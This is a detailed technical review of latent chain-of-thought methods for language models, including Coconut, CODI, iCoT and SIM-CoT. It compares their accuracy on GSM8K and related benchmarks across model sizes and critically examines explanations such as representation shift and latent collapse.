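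The last row is close to a test of representation shift within the method. The latent model in that row is trained to take semantic embeddings as input and produce contextual ones. In the discretized mode, the encoder gives it semantic embeddings, as in training. In the continuous mode, it gets its own contextual outputs back, and accuracy falls by 11 points on GSM8K and 15 on Blocksworld. The Blocksworld result fits the idea that unfamiliar inputs cause the drop, because the purely semantic model loses only 2 points there. The GSM8K result is less clear, because the purely semantic model loses 9 points even though its inputs are still semantic embeddings.

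Hwang and colleagues report a 0.7-point difference between the two modes on mathematics, but the best GSM8K scores in their results table are 40.3% and 38.3%, a difference of 2.0 points. This is still small, though it compares only the best variant in each mode, which leaves out the large losses in two of the four rows.

### GPT-2 Medium and Large

Hwang and colleagues compared the model sizes on CommonsenseQA. They report that written reasoning improved as GPT-2 grew and that their method was "comparable to, and in some cases exceeding, CoT" while reasoning in vectors. They give the scores only in a chart, and they call the plotted method Ctx-B in the caption but Ctx-C in the text. On GPT-2 Small, Ctx-B scores slightly above CoT-SFT and Ctx-C slightly below, so which method came out ahead depends on which label is correct.

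The training also changed with size:

| Latent model for CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | all | all | small added matrices (LoRA) |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Epochs | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Evaluated every | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 2 epochs |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A more important difference for the comparison is that GPT-2 Large was evaluated 150 times and the other models 30 times. If the reported score could come from any of these evaluations, GPT-2 Large had five times as many chances at a high one. The test set has only 611 questions, so a score near 37% has a standard error of about 2 points, and picking the best of 150 scores could hide a modest loss in accuracy.

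CommonsenseQA also doesn't test arithmetic, where Coconut's losses on Llama occurred. Its common-sense questions depend more on knowledge than on a precise chain of calculations.

Hwang and colleagues report one GSM8K result above the small size, for a hybrid that combines a GPT-2 Medium latent model with an encoder and decoder from GPT-2 Small, trained with Ctx-C. The hybrid scored 42.23%, against 47.69% for GPT-2 Medium with CoT-SFT. It keeps a little over 88% of CoT accuracy, almost the same share as Ctx-C keeps on GPT-2 Small in continuous mode. The gap is 5.5 points, compared with 5.1 on the small model in that mode. They don't state which mode the hybrid used. Compared with the small model in discretized mode, the gap would have narrowed from 6.3 points to 5.5.

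The hybrid is also relevant to representation shift, because its latent model has to work with vectors of a different length from a different network and has only a small translation layer at each end to help. This evidently works with around 370,000 training examples. Hwang and colleagues chose GSM8K for the test because early trials suggested that a dataset of reasonable size helps keep the translation stable, so the hybrid might not have worked with the 8,500 examples of CommonsenseQA.

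Increasing the model size from 124 to 355 million parameters therefore did not visibly hurt performance on GSM8K. The paper does not report a no-CoT score for GPT-2 Medium, so the gain over no-CoT at that size is unknown. It also does not report a GSM8K score for GPT-2 Large.

### The hypothesis of a widening gap

The paper's limitations section gives a more pessimistic picture than its results. Hwang and colleagues write that larger models were somewhat more sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), which could often widen the gap between their method and written reasoning. They also say that similar projects had seen the gap grow on models like Llama 3, but they cite none of those projects. Coconut's later results on Llama are consistent with this.

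Their explanation can be set out as an argument:

1. Pretraining adapts a model to a particular distribution of token embeddings.
2. Sentence vectors occupy a different and more compact region, because each has to summarise many tokens.
3. The mismatch between the two grows as models become larger and more extensively pretrained.
4. A larger mismatch makes the model harder to adapt without losing what it learned in pretraining.
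5. So latent reasoning should fall further behind written reasoning as models grow.

The first premise is close to a description of pretraining, and the second is plausible given how the encoder works. The argument depends mainly on the third, which Hwang and colleagues didn't measure. They neither compared the distance between sentence vectors and token embeddings across model sizes nor adapted the same model after different amounts of pretraining. For this premise they cite Hao and colleagues, who also suggested it without testing it. Experiments in which Springer and colleagues perturbed model parameters give the fourth premise some indirect support. The conclusion rests on informal observation, and the one published GSM8K comparison between model sizes doesn't show it.

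Another problem with the hypothesis is that the sensitivity that prompted it appeared within the GPT-2 family, where more pretraining data can't explain it. If the gap did widen there, model size was the more likely cause, and the effect of pretraining is still a separate guess.

Sensitivity to settings could even be the whole explanation. Large models might reason in sentence vectors as well as small ones do, but only within a narrower range of learning rates. Trying the same few settings at every size would then produce a gap to written reasoning that widens with model size, even if the mismatch between the two kinds of vector stayed constant. A thorough search at each size would close the gap if tuning was the problem, but would leave most of it if the mismatch was the cause. The paper doesn't report such a search.

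Other experiments could test this hypothesis. If it is correct, a late pretraining checkpoint should adapt worse than an early one from a model of the same size. Methods that keep the inputs closer to ordinary token embeddings should lose less performance on large models. A model that already handles such vectors during pretraining should not face a comparable gap.

Hwang and colleagues conjecture that the growing gap is one reason other researchers turned to pretraining. Dai, Liu and colleagues later took this approach in *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings* (2025), training models of up to 1.5 billion parameters from the start to predict vectors for several tokens at a time. Hwang and colleagues still prefer adapting existing models. They argue that a capable system should be able to move to more abstract units without being retrained from scratch,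 and that vectors tied to readable sentences are easier for people to inspect.

### Adding noise to the vectors

To test how fragile reasoning in vectors is, Hwang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to Ctx-C models at test time, with a probability of 50%. In the discretized mode, they added noise to either the latent model's input vector or its output vector. In the continuous mode, they added it to the predicted vector just before it became the next input. Accuracy fell faster on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA, and the discretized mode was more robust on both datasets.

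This is because decoding rounds off small errors. If noise slightly moves the latent model's predicted vector for 12 / 4 = 3, the decoder's token probabilities change a little, but it writes the same equation as long as the right token is still the most likely at each step. The encoder then produces the same vector as it would have without the noise. But if the noise is large enough to turn the 3 into a 2, decoding makes the error worse, because the encoder then produces the vector for a wrong equation.

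In the continuous mode nothing resets the error. Let δ_t be the error in the vector at step t. Considering only the effect of the latest vector, a small error develops approximately as

    δ_(t+1) ≈ J_t δ_t + ε_(t+1)

where J_t is a matrix that describes how strongly the next prediction responds to small changes in the current vector, and ε_(t+1) is any new error. If J_t shrinks errors, they fade away by themselves. If it stretches them, they grow at every step. Hwang and colleagues point out that the model would have to learn to pull its vectors back towards meaningful ones, which decoding does automatically. Arithmetic suffers more because a slightly wrong number usually makes the answer wrong, while a slightly different remark about fishing may still lead to the right choice.

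One of their examples looks like this kind of drift. The question is what hair begins to do as men get older, causing a receding hairline. Sentences decoded from the model's early layers and steps mention hair loss and balding, which fit the correct answer, "fall out". By the end, the decoded text is about the body becoming thinner, and the model chooses "thin out".

Without added noise, though, decoding doesn't help Ctx-C on GSM8K. The model scores 38.3% in the continuous mode and 37.1% in the discretized mode, so errors that build up between steps don't seem to explain why it scores below written reasoning on these short problems. On CommonsenseQA, decoding raises the score from 35.5% to 40.3%, even though that dataset was less sensitive to noise.

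Hwang and colleagues found that reasoning in vectors is fragile when they used the noise test to compare the two modes and the two datasets. They did not use the test to compare models that differ in size or pretraining, so their results don't show that this reasoning becomes more fragile with scale.

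## CODI: matching written reasoning on GPT-2 but not on Llama-1B

CODI feeds hidden states back into the model, as Coconut does, but trains it in one stage instead of gradually removing written steps. Shen and colleagues attribute Coconut's shortfall against written reasoning to forgetting between stages, and they chose single-stage training to avoid it. On GPT-2, CODI nearly matched CoT-SFT on GSM8k. On Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 6 points below CoT-SFT but at least 10 points above any published Coconut result on that model.

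CODI stands for continuous chain of thought via self-distillation. In distillation, one model (the student) usually learns to imitate another (the teacher), but CODI uses a single model as both student and teacher.

### How the model teaches itself

The model works through each training problem twice. As the teacher, it reads the question and learns to write the solution and the answer, as in CoT-SFT. As the student, it reads the question, produces six continuous thoughts between two markers, as in Coconut, and learns to write the answer. A small trained network P, called the projection, transforms each hidden state before the model takes it as its next input, so z_t = P(h_(t−1)).

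Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

    L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_match

The first is the usual cross-entropy loss on the written solution and answer, and the second is the same loss on the student's answer alone. The third connects the two tasks. Both versions introduce the answer with the words "The answer is:", and L_match compares the model's internal vectors at the colon:

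    L_match = (1/N) Σ_l | h_teacher^l − h_student^l | / σ^l

Here N is the number of layers, h^l is the vector at the colon after layer l, and σ^l is a measure of how widely the teacher's values vary at that layer, included to keep layers with large values from dominating the loss. The loss treats the teacher's vectors as fixed targets, so training pulls the student towards the teacher and not the reverse.

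The colon is the last token before the answer, so by that point the model needs to have worked out how the answer begins. Using a simplified form of attention, Shen and colleagues show that a written solution changes the vector at the colon roughly by adding a term to it:

    h_with solution ≈ h_without solution + shift(solution)

If the six thoughts can produce the same shift, the student should write the same answer. The derivation leaves out parts of real attention, so it motivates the loss but doesn't prove that it works. The loss also doesn't constrain any individual thought, which Wei and colleagues later addressed by giving each thought its own target.

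CODI leaves the last equation out of the training solutions. In the lawn problem, the teacher gets the first three equations but not 100 × 3 = 300. If that equation were included, the teacher could copy 300 from it, and the student would learn to match the result of copying instead of the result of a calculation.

Matching at a single position is less suitable when the answer is negative, because the token after the colon is then a minus sign and the model may not determine the number until the next position. Shen and colleagues found that removing problems with negative answers improved performance. They also note that the error signal has to travel back through at least six steps to reach the first thought, which could become a bigger obstacle with longer chains of thoughts.

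### Which parts matter

| Version of CODI on GPT-2 | GSM8k accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.7 |
| Separate teacher trained alongside; student also learns to write solutions | 42.7 |
| No projection | 42.5 |
| Separate teacher trained beforehand; student also learns to write solutions | 42.2 |
| Last equation kept | 31.7 |
| Separate teacher trained beforehand; student learns only the latent task | 27.1 |
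| No matching loss | 24.5 |
| No-CoT baseline | 19.1 |

With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the top four rows are hard to tell apart. Using one model as both teacher and student is convenient, but it adds little accuracy as long as the student also learns to write solutions. Accuracy falls by 15 points or more when the student doesn't learn to write them.

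CODI has no curriculum, so it can't forget anything between stages. Yet without the matching loss, it scores almost 10 points below Coconut's 34.1%. The thoughts therefore need some guidance even when there are no stages. Coconut gets this guidance from its curriculum, and CODI gets it from the matching loss. CODI plausibly does avoid forgetting, because the model practises whole written solutions throughout training, but the ablations don't separate that benefit from the benefit of better guidance.

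The projection is the part most relevant to representation shift, since it can turn hidden states into vectors that are easier for the model to use as inputs. It adds only 1.2 points on GPT-2. All of these ablations use GPT-2, so they don't test whether the projection matters more in a heavily pretrained model.

### From GPT-2 to larger and more heavily pretrained models

Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KaVa*, trained CODI on two further models, Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Their results and the original ones on GSM8k are:

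| Reported by | Base model | No-CoT | CODI | CoT-SFT | Gain (points) | Share of CoT kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-2 | 19.1 | 43.7 | 44.1 | 24.6 | 99% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 | 24.7 | 90% |
| Kuzina and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 41.7 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 19.3 | 83% |
| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.5 | 37.5 | 50.6 | 6.0 | 74% |

In the first two rows, moving from GPT-2 to Llama 1B raises the no-CoT and CODI scores by about 12 points each and the CoT-SFT score by 17.5. CODI's advantage over direct answers is therefore about the same on both models, but CODI shows none of the larger model's extra gain from written reasoning. It closes 98% of the gap between no-CoT and CoT-SFT on GPT-2 and 80% on Llama 1B.

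CODI's shortfall on GPT-2 is about five test problems, well within sampling error. On Llama 1B it is about 79 problems, or three standard errors. Even so, CODI transfers to the 1B model far better than Coconut, whose gain there was only 4 to 6 points in two of the independent sets of runs. CODI also answers about 2.7 times as fast as CoT-SFT on both models, taking 0.062 seconds per problem instead of 0.17 on GPT-2 and 0.27 instead of 0.73 on Llama.

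Shen and colleagues report results from only one CODI training run per model, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. Wu, Teng and Tu (2025) give some reason to worry about this variation in *Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration*. Their method, PCCoT, follows CODI's training but updates all the thoughts at once for a chosen number of rounds. It is equivalent to CODI when it uses as many rounds as thoughts. They trained each GPT-2 version three times and found that results varied more between runs when they used more rounds.

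The Qwen result is hard to explain by size alone, because the model has fewer than half the parameters of Llama 1B, yet CODI does worst on it. Qwen2.5 and Llama were both pretrained on trillions of tokens, so heavy pretraining could be the common factor. However, Kuzina and colleagues were testing their own method and may have tuned CODI less.

Their method, KaVa, is also evidence against hidden-state inputs being the cause of CODI's shortfall. It feeds projected hidden states back as CODI does, but adds a loss that matches the student's stored attention vectors to a compressed version of the teacher's. On the same Qwen model it scores 46.9%, or 93% of the CoT-SFT score. KaVa also produces its 24 thoughts in parallel, so the loss isn't the only difference, but a small, heavily pretrained model can evidently learn to use hidden-state inputs with suitable training.

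### Intermediate results inside the thoughts

On GPT-2, some of CODI's thoughts can be read by passing them through the output layer and looking at the most probable tokens. In one problem, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as far on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total from Monday through Wednesday. The hidden state at the opening marker decodes to 24, the distance for Tuesday. The second, fourth and sixth thoughts decode to 28, the total for the first two days, while the thoughts between them decode to punctuation. The model then gives the correct answer, 13 miles for Wednesday.

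Shen and colleagues checked how general this is by comparing decoded thoughts with the reference solutions on only the problems the model answered correctly. The intermediate results matched in 97.1% of one-step problems and 75.0% of three-step problems. A result counted as a match if the number was among the top five tokens.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on Llama 3.2 1B and found that the strict alternation between numbers and filler disappears. It attributes the pattern more to the GPT-2 family than to CODI's training. So Llama may use its thoughts differently from GPT-2, even though CODI's gain over no-CoT is the same on both models. Llama's thoughts may still hold numbers, since a vector can store a number in a form that the output layer doesn't reveal.

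### iCoT on larger models

The case against curricula depends heavily on iCoT's GSM8k score of 19.0% on Llama 1B, which is well below the no-CoT score. On that model, iCoT also scores lower than no-CoT on SVAMP (40.9% against 44.1%) and GSM-Hard (4.4% against 7.1%).

The method's developers had more success with large models. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, reported these GSM8k scores:

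| Base model | No-CoT | iCoT | CoT-SFT | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 | 17 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 | 18 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 | 13 |

The gain nearly disappears on Phi-3, but most of it returns on Mistral 7B, which is almost twice as large. A curriculum can therefore work on a model with billions of parameters, and the failure on Llama 1B does not happen with every model larger than GPT-2.

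iCoT is also fragile on GPT-2 itself. Every removal changes the task abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer each time and, in about 2% of cases, remove a few extra tokens early to prepare the model for the next step. While learning seven-digit multiplication, GPT-2's accuracy briefly fell to zero and then recovered. Without either precaution it didn't recover, and removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 also made training fail. On nine-digit multiplication, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended with one success and one failure.

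The 19.0% on Llama 1B could come from an unlucky run or an unsuitable schedule. Shen and colleagues report only one run. They attribute the result to forgetting, but testing that would require measuring how well the model still performs the earlier stages. Forgetting remains a reasonable guess, but the Mistral result means it can't be a general rule about large models.

### New kinds of test problem

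Shen and colleagues also tested their GSM8k models on SVAMP, GSM-Hard and MultiArith without further training. On GPT-2, CODI scored slightly higher than CoT-SFT on all three. On Llama 1B the order reversed:

| Test set | Ahead on GPT-2 | CODI on Llama 1B (%) | CoT-SFT on Llama 1B (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | CODI | 61.1 | 66.7 | −5.6 | 2.1 |
| GSM-Hard | CODI | 12.8 | 15.6 | −2.8 | 1.4 |
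| MultiArith | CODI | 96.1 | 99.3 | −3.2 | 0.9 |

The standard errors again treat the two scores as independent, so they are probably a little too large. CODI's leads on GPT-2 are all smaller than two standard errors, which is roughly 4 points on SVAMP, 2 on GSM-Hard and 3.5 on MultiArith. The leads are consistent with CODI and CoT-SFT being equally good on GPT-2, so CODI's apparent advantage under test-data shift was never firmly established.

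The deficits on Llama are harder to dismiss because they are two to three standard errors. The MultiArith deficit is less certain, because the reported score of 96.1% doesn't fit the stated size of 500 problems. One run on 500 problems can only give a multiple of 0.2%, but 173 correct answers out of 180 would give 96.1%. With 180 problems, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and the deficit would be two standard errors instead of more than three.

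Other groups found similar deficits. In Kuzina and colleagues' runs on Llama 3B, CODI trailed CoT-SFT by 5.6 points on SVAMP and 6.6 on GSM-Hard, and it trailed on both with Qwen too. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) reports gaps of 6.0 and 5.6 points on the same two test sets with a 3B Llama. In that paper CODI scored higher on MultiArith, at 99.7% against 97.8%, but both scores are so close to 100% that the test barely separates the two methods.

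Most of the reversal on unfamiliar problems with Llama is the same shortfall that CODI already shows on the familiar test set. On the 1B model, CODI keeps 90% of CoT accuracy on ordinary GSM8k problems, and on the unfamiliar sets it keeps 92% on SVAMP and 97% on MultiArith. GSM-Hard is the exception, with 82% kept on the 1B model and 69% in Kuzina and colleagues' 3B run, compared with 83% on GSM8k in the same run. GSM-Hard's huge numbers may be hard to fit into a few vectors, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can spread a long number over several tokens.

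### Overfitting and unequal training

Shen and colleagues explain CODI's GPT-2 leads by overfitting, meaning that a model learns details of its training data that don't help on new problems. CoT-SFT has to reproduce each solution token by token, so it can pick up superficial habits of wording, while continuous thoughts don't have to copy any text. The accuracies on the training problems fit this account:

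| Model and method | Training problems (%) | GSM8k test (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoT-SFT | 99.1 | 44.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 81.5 | 43.7 | 37.8 |
| Llama 1B, CoT-SFT | 98.9 | 61.6 | 37.3 |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 95.0 | 55.6 | 39.4 |

On GPT-2, CODI fits the training data much less closely than CoT-SFT does but scores almost as well on the test. On Llama, it fits the training data nearly as closely as CoT-SFT, so any protection against overfitting should mostly disappear, which is consistent with the reversal. But losing that protection would only bring CODI level with CoT-SFT, so it doesn't explain why CODI falls 6 points behind on ordinary GSM8k problems. The explanation also fits the GPT-2 results poorly, because less overfitting should help on the GSM8k test too, and CODI has no lead there.

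The 95.0% accuracy on the training problems is also relevant to representation shift, because Llama might do worse on them if it couldn't use hidden states as inputs. But Llama could also reach 95.0% by memorising answers, and ruling that out would require a no-CoT training accuracy.

The length of CODI's training also differed between the two models, as it did with Coconut. Wei and colleagues list 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.003 for GPT-2, 10 epochs at 0.0008 for Llama 1B, and 6 epochs at 0.0001 for an 8B Llama. Shen and colleagues weight the three losses equally on GPT-2 but give the matching loss a much larger weight on Llama, which strengthens the teacher's influence. Fewer epochs would normally reduce memorisation, so the rise in CODI's training accuracy from 81.5% to 95.0% probably comes from the larger model.

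The overfitting explanation could be tested directly by stopping CoT-SFT on GPT-2 early, when training accuracy reaches about 81.5%, and comparing that checkpoint with CODI on the three unfamiliar test sets. If CODI's small leads come from overfitting in CoT-SFT, they should disappear in this comparison.

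## SIM-CoT: supervising each continuous thought to prevent collapse

SIM-CoT (supervised implicit chain of thought) gives each continuous thought its own training target, which CODI's matching loss does not do. A second model is trained to generate each reasoning step from the corresponding thought. Wei and colleagues designed SIM-CoT after finding that Coconut could fail badly on GPT-2 when they gave it more thoughts.

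### The drop at the fifth pair

Wei and colleagues kept Coconut's setting of two continuous thoughts per reasoning step, so they added thoughts in pairs. Accuracy on GSM8k generally rose from one pair to four. With a fifth pair it fell to as low as 12.5%, below the 19.1% of a model that answers directly, and it fluctuated after that. The jump in training loss that Hao and colleagues saw with three thoughts per step may be a milder form of the same problem.

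More thoughts seem to raise the risk of a failed run, but Coconut doesn't break down at a fixed number. Wei and colleagues measured a healthy model with five pairs as well as a failed one, and the Coconut runs in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* stayed above 31% with as many as 21 thoughts.

### What a failed model looks like

Wei and colleagues first passed the thoughts through the output layer and looked at the eight most probable tokens for each. The thoughts decode to both numbers and operators in a working model, but almost entirely to numbers in the failed one. For the lawn problem's third equation, 12 / 4 = 3, such a failed model might still represent the 12 and the 4 but no longer represent the division.

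They also measured two distances, where μ is the average of all the token embeddings:

    distance between thoughts = average of ‖z_i − z_j‖ over all pairs i, j
    distance to the centre    = average of ‖z_k − μ‖ over all k

| Coconut model | Distance between thoughts | Distance to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pair | 20.30 | 36.20 |
| 2 pairs | 23.46 | 28.82 |
| 4 pairs | 27.56 | 27.83 |
| 5 pairs, healthy | 28.34 | 28.34 |
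| 5 pairs, failed | 4.21 | 39.39 |
| With SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 |

Latent collapse can be defined as the distance between thoughts (first column) falling to a small fraction of its value in a healthy model with the same number of thoughts. In the failed model, this distance is 15% of the healthy value.

The second column is harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues take the rise to 39.39 as a sign that collapsing thoughts drift away from the token embeddings, which would be a form of representation shift. But the model with one pair has not collapsed, and its distance is almost as large, at 36.20. The centre is also an average that matches no token, so distance from it is a crude measure of how unfamiliar a vector is.

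Collapse can take other forms. In *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026), a Coconut model scores below its no-CoT baseline, and its thoughts repeatedly decode to the row of hash signs that introduces the answer in GSM8k.

### A target for every thought

SIM-CoT adds a decoder with the same architecture as the base model. If step k consists of the tokens y_(k,1), y_(k,2) and so on, the decoder's loss is

    L_step = − Σ_k Σ_t log p_dec(y_(k,t) | z_k, y_(k,1), ..., y_(k,t−1))

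and the total loss is λ_step L_step + λ_ans L_ans, where L_ans is the usual loss on the answer and the λs are weights. The decoder receives the thought z_k and the earlier tokens of the same step, but not the question or the other thoughts. In the lawn problem, it can reliably write 12 / 4 = 3 only if the third thought contains that equation. If the second and third thoughts were nearly identical, the decoder couldn't write two different equations from them, so collapse would directly increase the loss.

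The decoder also gives each thought a shorter path to its training signal. With ℓ_k as the loss on step k, the signal that reaches z_k is

    dL/dz_k = λ_step dℓ_k/dz_k + (signal from later steps and the answer)

The first term passes only through the decoder. Part of the second term's signal must pass back through every later thought, although attention also provides some shorter routes.

The long path doesn't seem to be the only difficulty. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) measured the signal at each of six thoughts in a GPT-2 trained only on final answers. It was strongest at the first thought, even though that thought is furthest from the answer. They conclude that the model comes to rely on the first thought and makes little use of the later ones. Giving each thought its own target would counter that as well.

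SIM-CoT discards the decoder after training, so it runs as fast as the method it builds on. On Llama 1B with CODI, a 1B decoder raised GSM8k accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but 3B and 8B decoders lowered it to about 50%. Wei and colleagues suggest that a decoder from the same model can decode the thoughts more easily.

### Results from GPT-2 to 8 billion parameters

SIM-CoT can be added to either Coconut or CODI. Wei and colleagues used only CODI for the two largest models:

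| Base model | Built on | Without SIM-CoT | With SIM-CoT | CoT-SFT | Improvement | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 8.2 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
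| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 3.0 | 7.6 |

The improvement shows no clear trend with model size. On CODI it ranges from 0.6 to 3.4 points, and each difference is less than two standard errors. The remaining gap to written reasoning grows from almost nothing on GPT-2 to between 7 and 10 points on the two largest models, though it is slightly smaller at 8B than at 3B.

SIM-CoT on CODI improves on direct answers (no CoT) by about as much on Llama 8B (24.6 points) as on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 (23.5 points). The gain is 27.3 points on Llama 1B and 24.0 on Llama 3B. SIM-CoT falls further behind written reasoning on the Llama models because written reasoning improves more over direct answers there than it does on GPT-2.

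Coconut does much worse on Llama than on GPT-2. Even with SIM-CoT, its score is lower on the 1B model, and its gain over no-CoT falls from 25.7 points to 13.4. Without SIM-CoT, Coconut trails written reasoning by 25.2 points on Llama 1B, and adding SIM-CoT's target for every step closes only 9.0 points of that gap. This suggests that weak supervision of individual thoughts is not the main reason Coconut transfers badly.

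On the shifted test sets, SIM-CoT built on CODI compares with CoT-SFT as follows:

| Base model | GSM-Hard, SIM-CoT | GSM-Hard, CoT-SFT | MultiArith, SIM-CoT | MultiArith, CoT-SFT | SVAMP, SIM-CoT | SVAMP, CoT-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 42.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.7 | 13.9 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.6 | 17.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 74.9 | 71.0 |
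| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 16.5 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 79.4 | 73.1 |

SIM-CoT beats written reasoning on SVAMP with 3B and 8B models, though it trails on ordinary GSM8k problems. Most of the SVAMP lead comes from CODI, which scored 73.3% at 3B and 78.1% at 8B without SIM-CoT. The lead is also doubtful because other groups found CODI about 6 points behind CoT-SFT on SVAMP with a 3B Llama.

A later rerun supports these doubts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained the same methods on four base models, using CODI as the basis for SIM-CoT:

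| GSM8k accuracy (%) | CODI | SIM-CoT | CoT-SFT | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 42.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.4 | 42.1 | 59.8 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 63.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.3 | 61.4 | 71.3 | 9.9 |

On SVAMP with the 3B model, SIM-CoT scored 71.7%, close to the 74.9% in the original paper. CoT-SFT scored 78.0%, compared with 71.0% in the original, so SIM-CoT trails it instead of leading. The GSM-Hard results are more consistent, since SIM-CoT trails CoT-SFT at 3B in both papers, by 2.4 and 6.5 points.

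The rerun also removes one possible explanation for the gap at 3B. In the original experiments, the larger models may have had fewer thoughts, since the 3B and 8B models produced an average of 7.2 tokens per problem, counting thoughts, while the 1B model produced 13.2. In Li and colleagues' rerun, the 1B and 3B models both averaged 13.2, and the gap at 3B was still almost 10 points.

Qwen has the largest gap, as it did in Kuzina and colleagues' CODI runs, which is further evidence that size isn't the only cause. But Qwen also does unusually well with written steps for its size, so a latent method has to score higher to match it.

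### Thoughts that remain similar

SIM-CoT doesn't make all the thoughts distinct. Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between GPT-2's six thoughts on 100 test problems. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. With SIM-CoT, the first three thoughts had an average similarity of 0.59 and the last three had 0.81, which they call tail collapse. The likely cause is that 99% of the training solutions have fewer than six steps, so the last thoughts often have no target.

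In CODI, thoughts 1, 3 and 5 resembled one another, as did thoughts 2, 4 and 6, but the two groups differed. This matches the alternation between intermediate results and punctuation that Shen and colleagues found on GPT-2. CODI performs nearly as well as written reasoning on GPT-2, so thoughts can be similar without hurting performance much. The similarity among SIM-CoT's last thoughts may be harmless too, since Wei and colleagues observed that once the model has reached its answer, the remaining thoughts repeat it.

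Li and colleagues removed both patterns on GPT-2 by matching the thoughts to the whole written solution instead of pairing each thought with one step. Their method beats SIM-CoT by 2.3 points on GPT-2, 0.5 on Llama 1B and 2.1 on Llama 3B. On Llama 3B it still trails CoT-SFT by 7.8 points, so the leftover similarity probably explains little of the gap there.

### Thoughts as a path

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, treated the six thoughts of a GPT-2 model as points on a path and compared the length of each move with the one before it:

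    λ(t) = log( ‖z_(t+1) − z_t‖ / ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖ )

A negative value means that the moves are getting shorter. Across 8,792 GSM8k problems, CODI's average was negative at every step, so its thoughts gradually settled. Coconut's average had a sharp positive peak at the third step. With SIM-CoT, Coconut's peak disappeared and CODI's moves shrank faster, but the overall shape of each method's paths changed little. CODI's faster settling is probably tail collapse measured in another way.

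This is limited evidence about stability. Duraipandian and colleagues call λ(t) a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity, which describes how quickly two almost identical starting points move apart. But they calculate it from the lengths of steps along one path, and a path can take longer steps without being sensitive to small errors. They also used models that different groups had trained, so the decoder may not be the only difference between the versions with and without SIM-CoT.

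Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, put a formula to the build-up of errors that Hwang and colleagues described. If every thought adds random noise and the model multiplies existing errors by a factor L at each step, the expected squared error after M thoughts is

    (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²) × (squared noise per thought)

With six thoughts, the multiplier is 2.6 for L = 0.8, 6 for L = 1 and 18 for L = 1.2. But if a model shrinks all differences, not just errors, successive thoughts also converge, which in the extreme would be latent collapse. A good latent reasoner has to suppress noise while keeping the differences between steps.

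### Weak supervision or unfamiliar inputs

The failed and healthy models with five pairs both started from GPT-2, which had not been trained to take hidden states as inputs, so the difference between them arose during training.

SIM-CoT's success is consistent with the idea that the training signal was too weak, but it doesn't rule out representation shift, because adding the decoder changes the vectors as well as the signal. A decoder from the same language model can decode some vectors more easily than others, and those vectors may also be easier for the base model to use as inputs.

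Chen and colleagues came closer to separating the two explanations. On GPT-2, they compared a SIM-CoT-style decoder with a loss that pulls each thought towards the average embedding of the tokens in its step:

| Training on GPT-2 | Thoughts per step | GSM8k accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | none | 18.7 |
| Answer only | six in total | 18.3 |
| Answer only, with decoder | six in total | 18.2 |
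| Curriculum | 1 | 31.2 |
| Curriculum, pulled towards embeddings | 1 | 23.2 |
| Curriculum, with decoder | 1 | 34.9 |
| Curriculum, with decoder | 2 | 39.1 |
| CoT-SFT | none | 43.1 |

Pulling the thoughts towards familiar vectors lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, when it should have helped if unfamiliar inputs were the main problem on GPT-2. Averaging a step's embeddings discards information such as token order, but a model given the correct averages as input reached 41.2%, so they contain most of what it needs. The model seems to have trouble learning to produce them.

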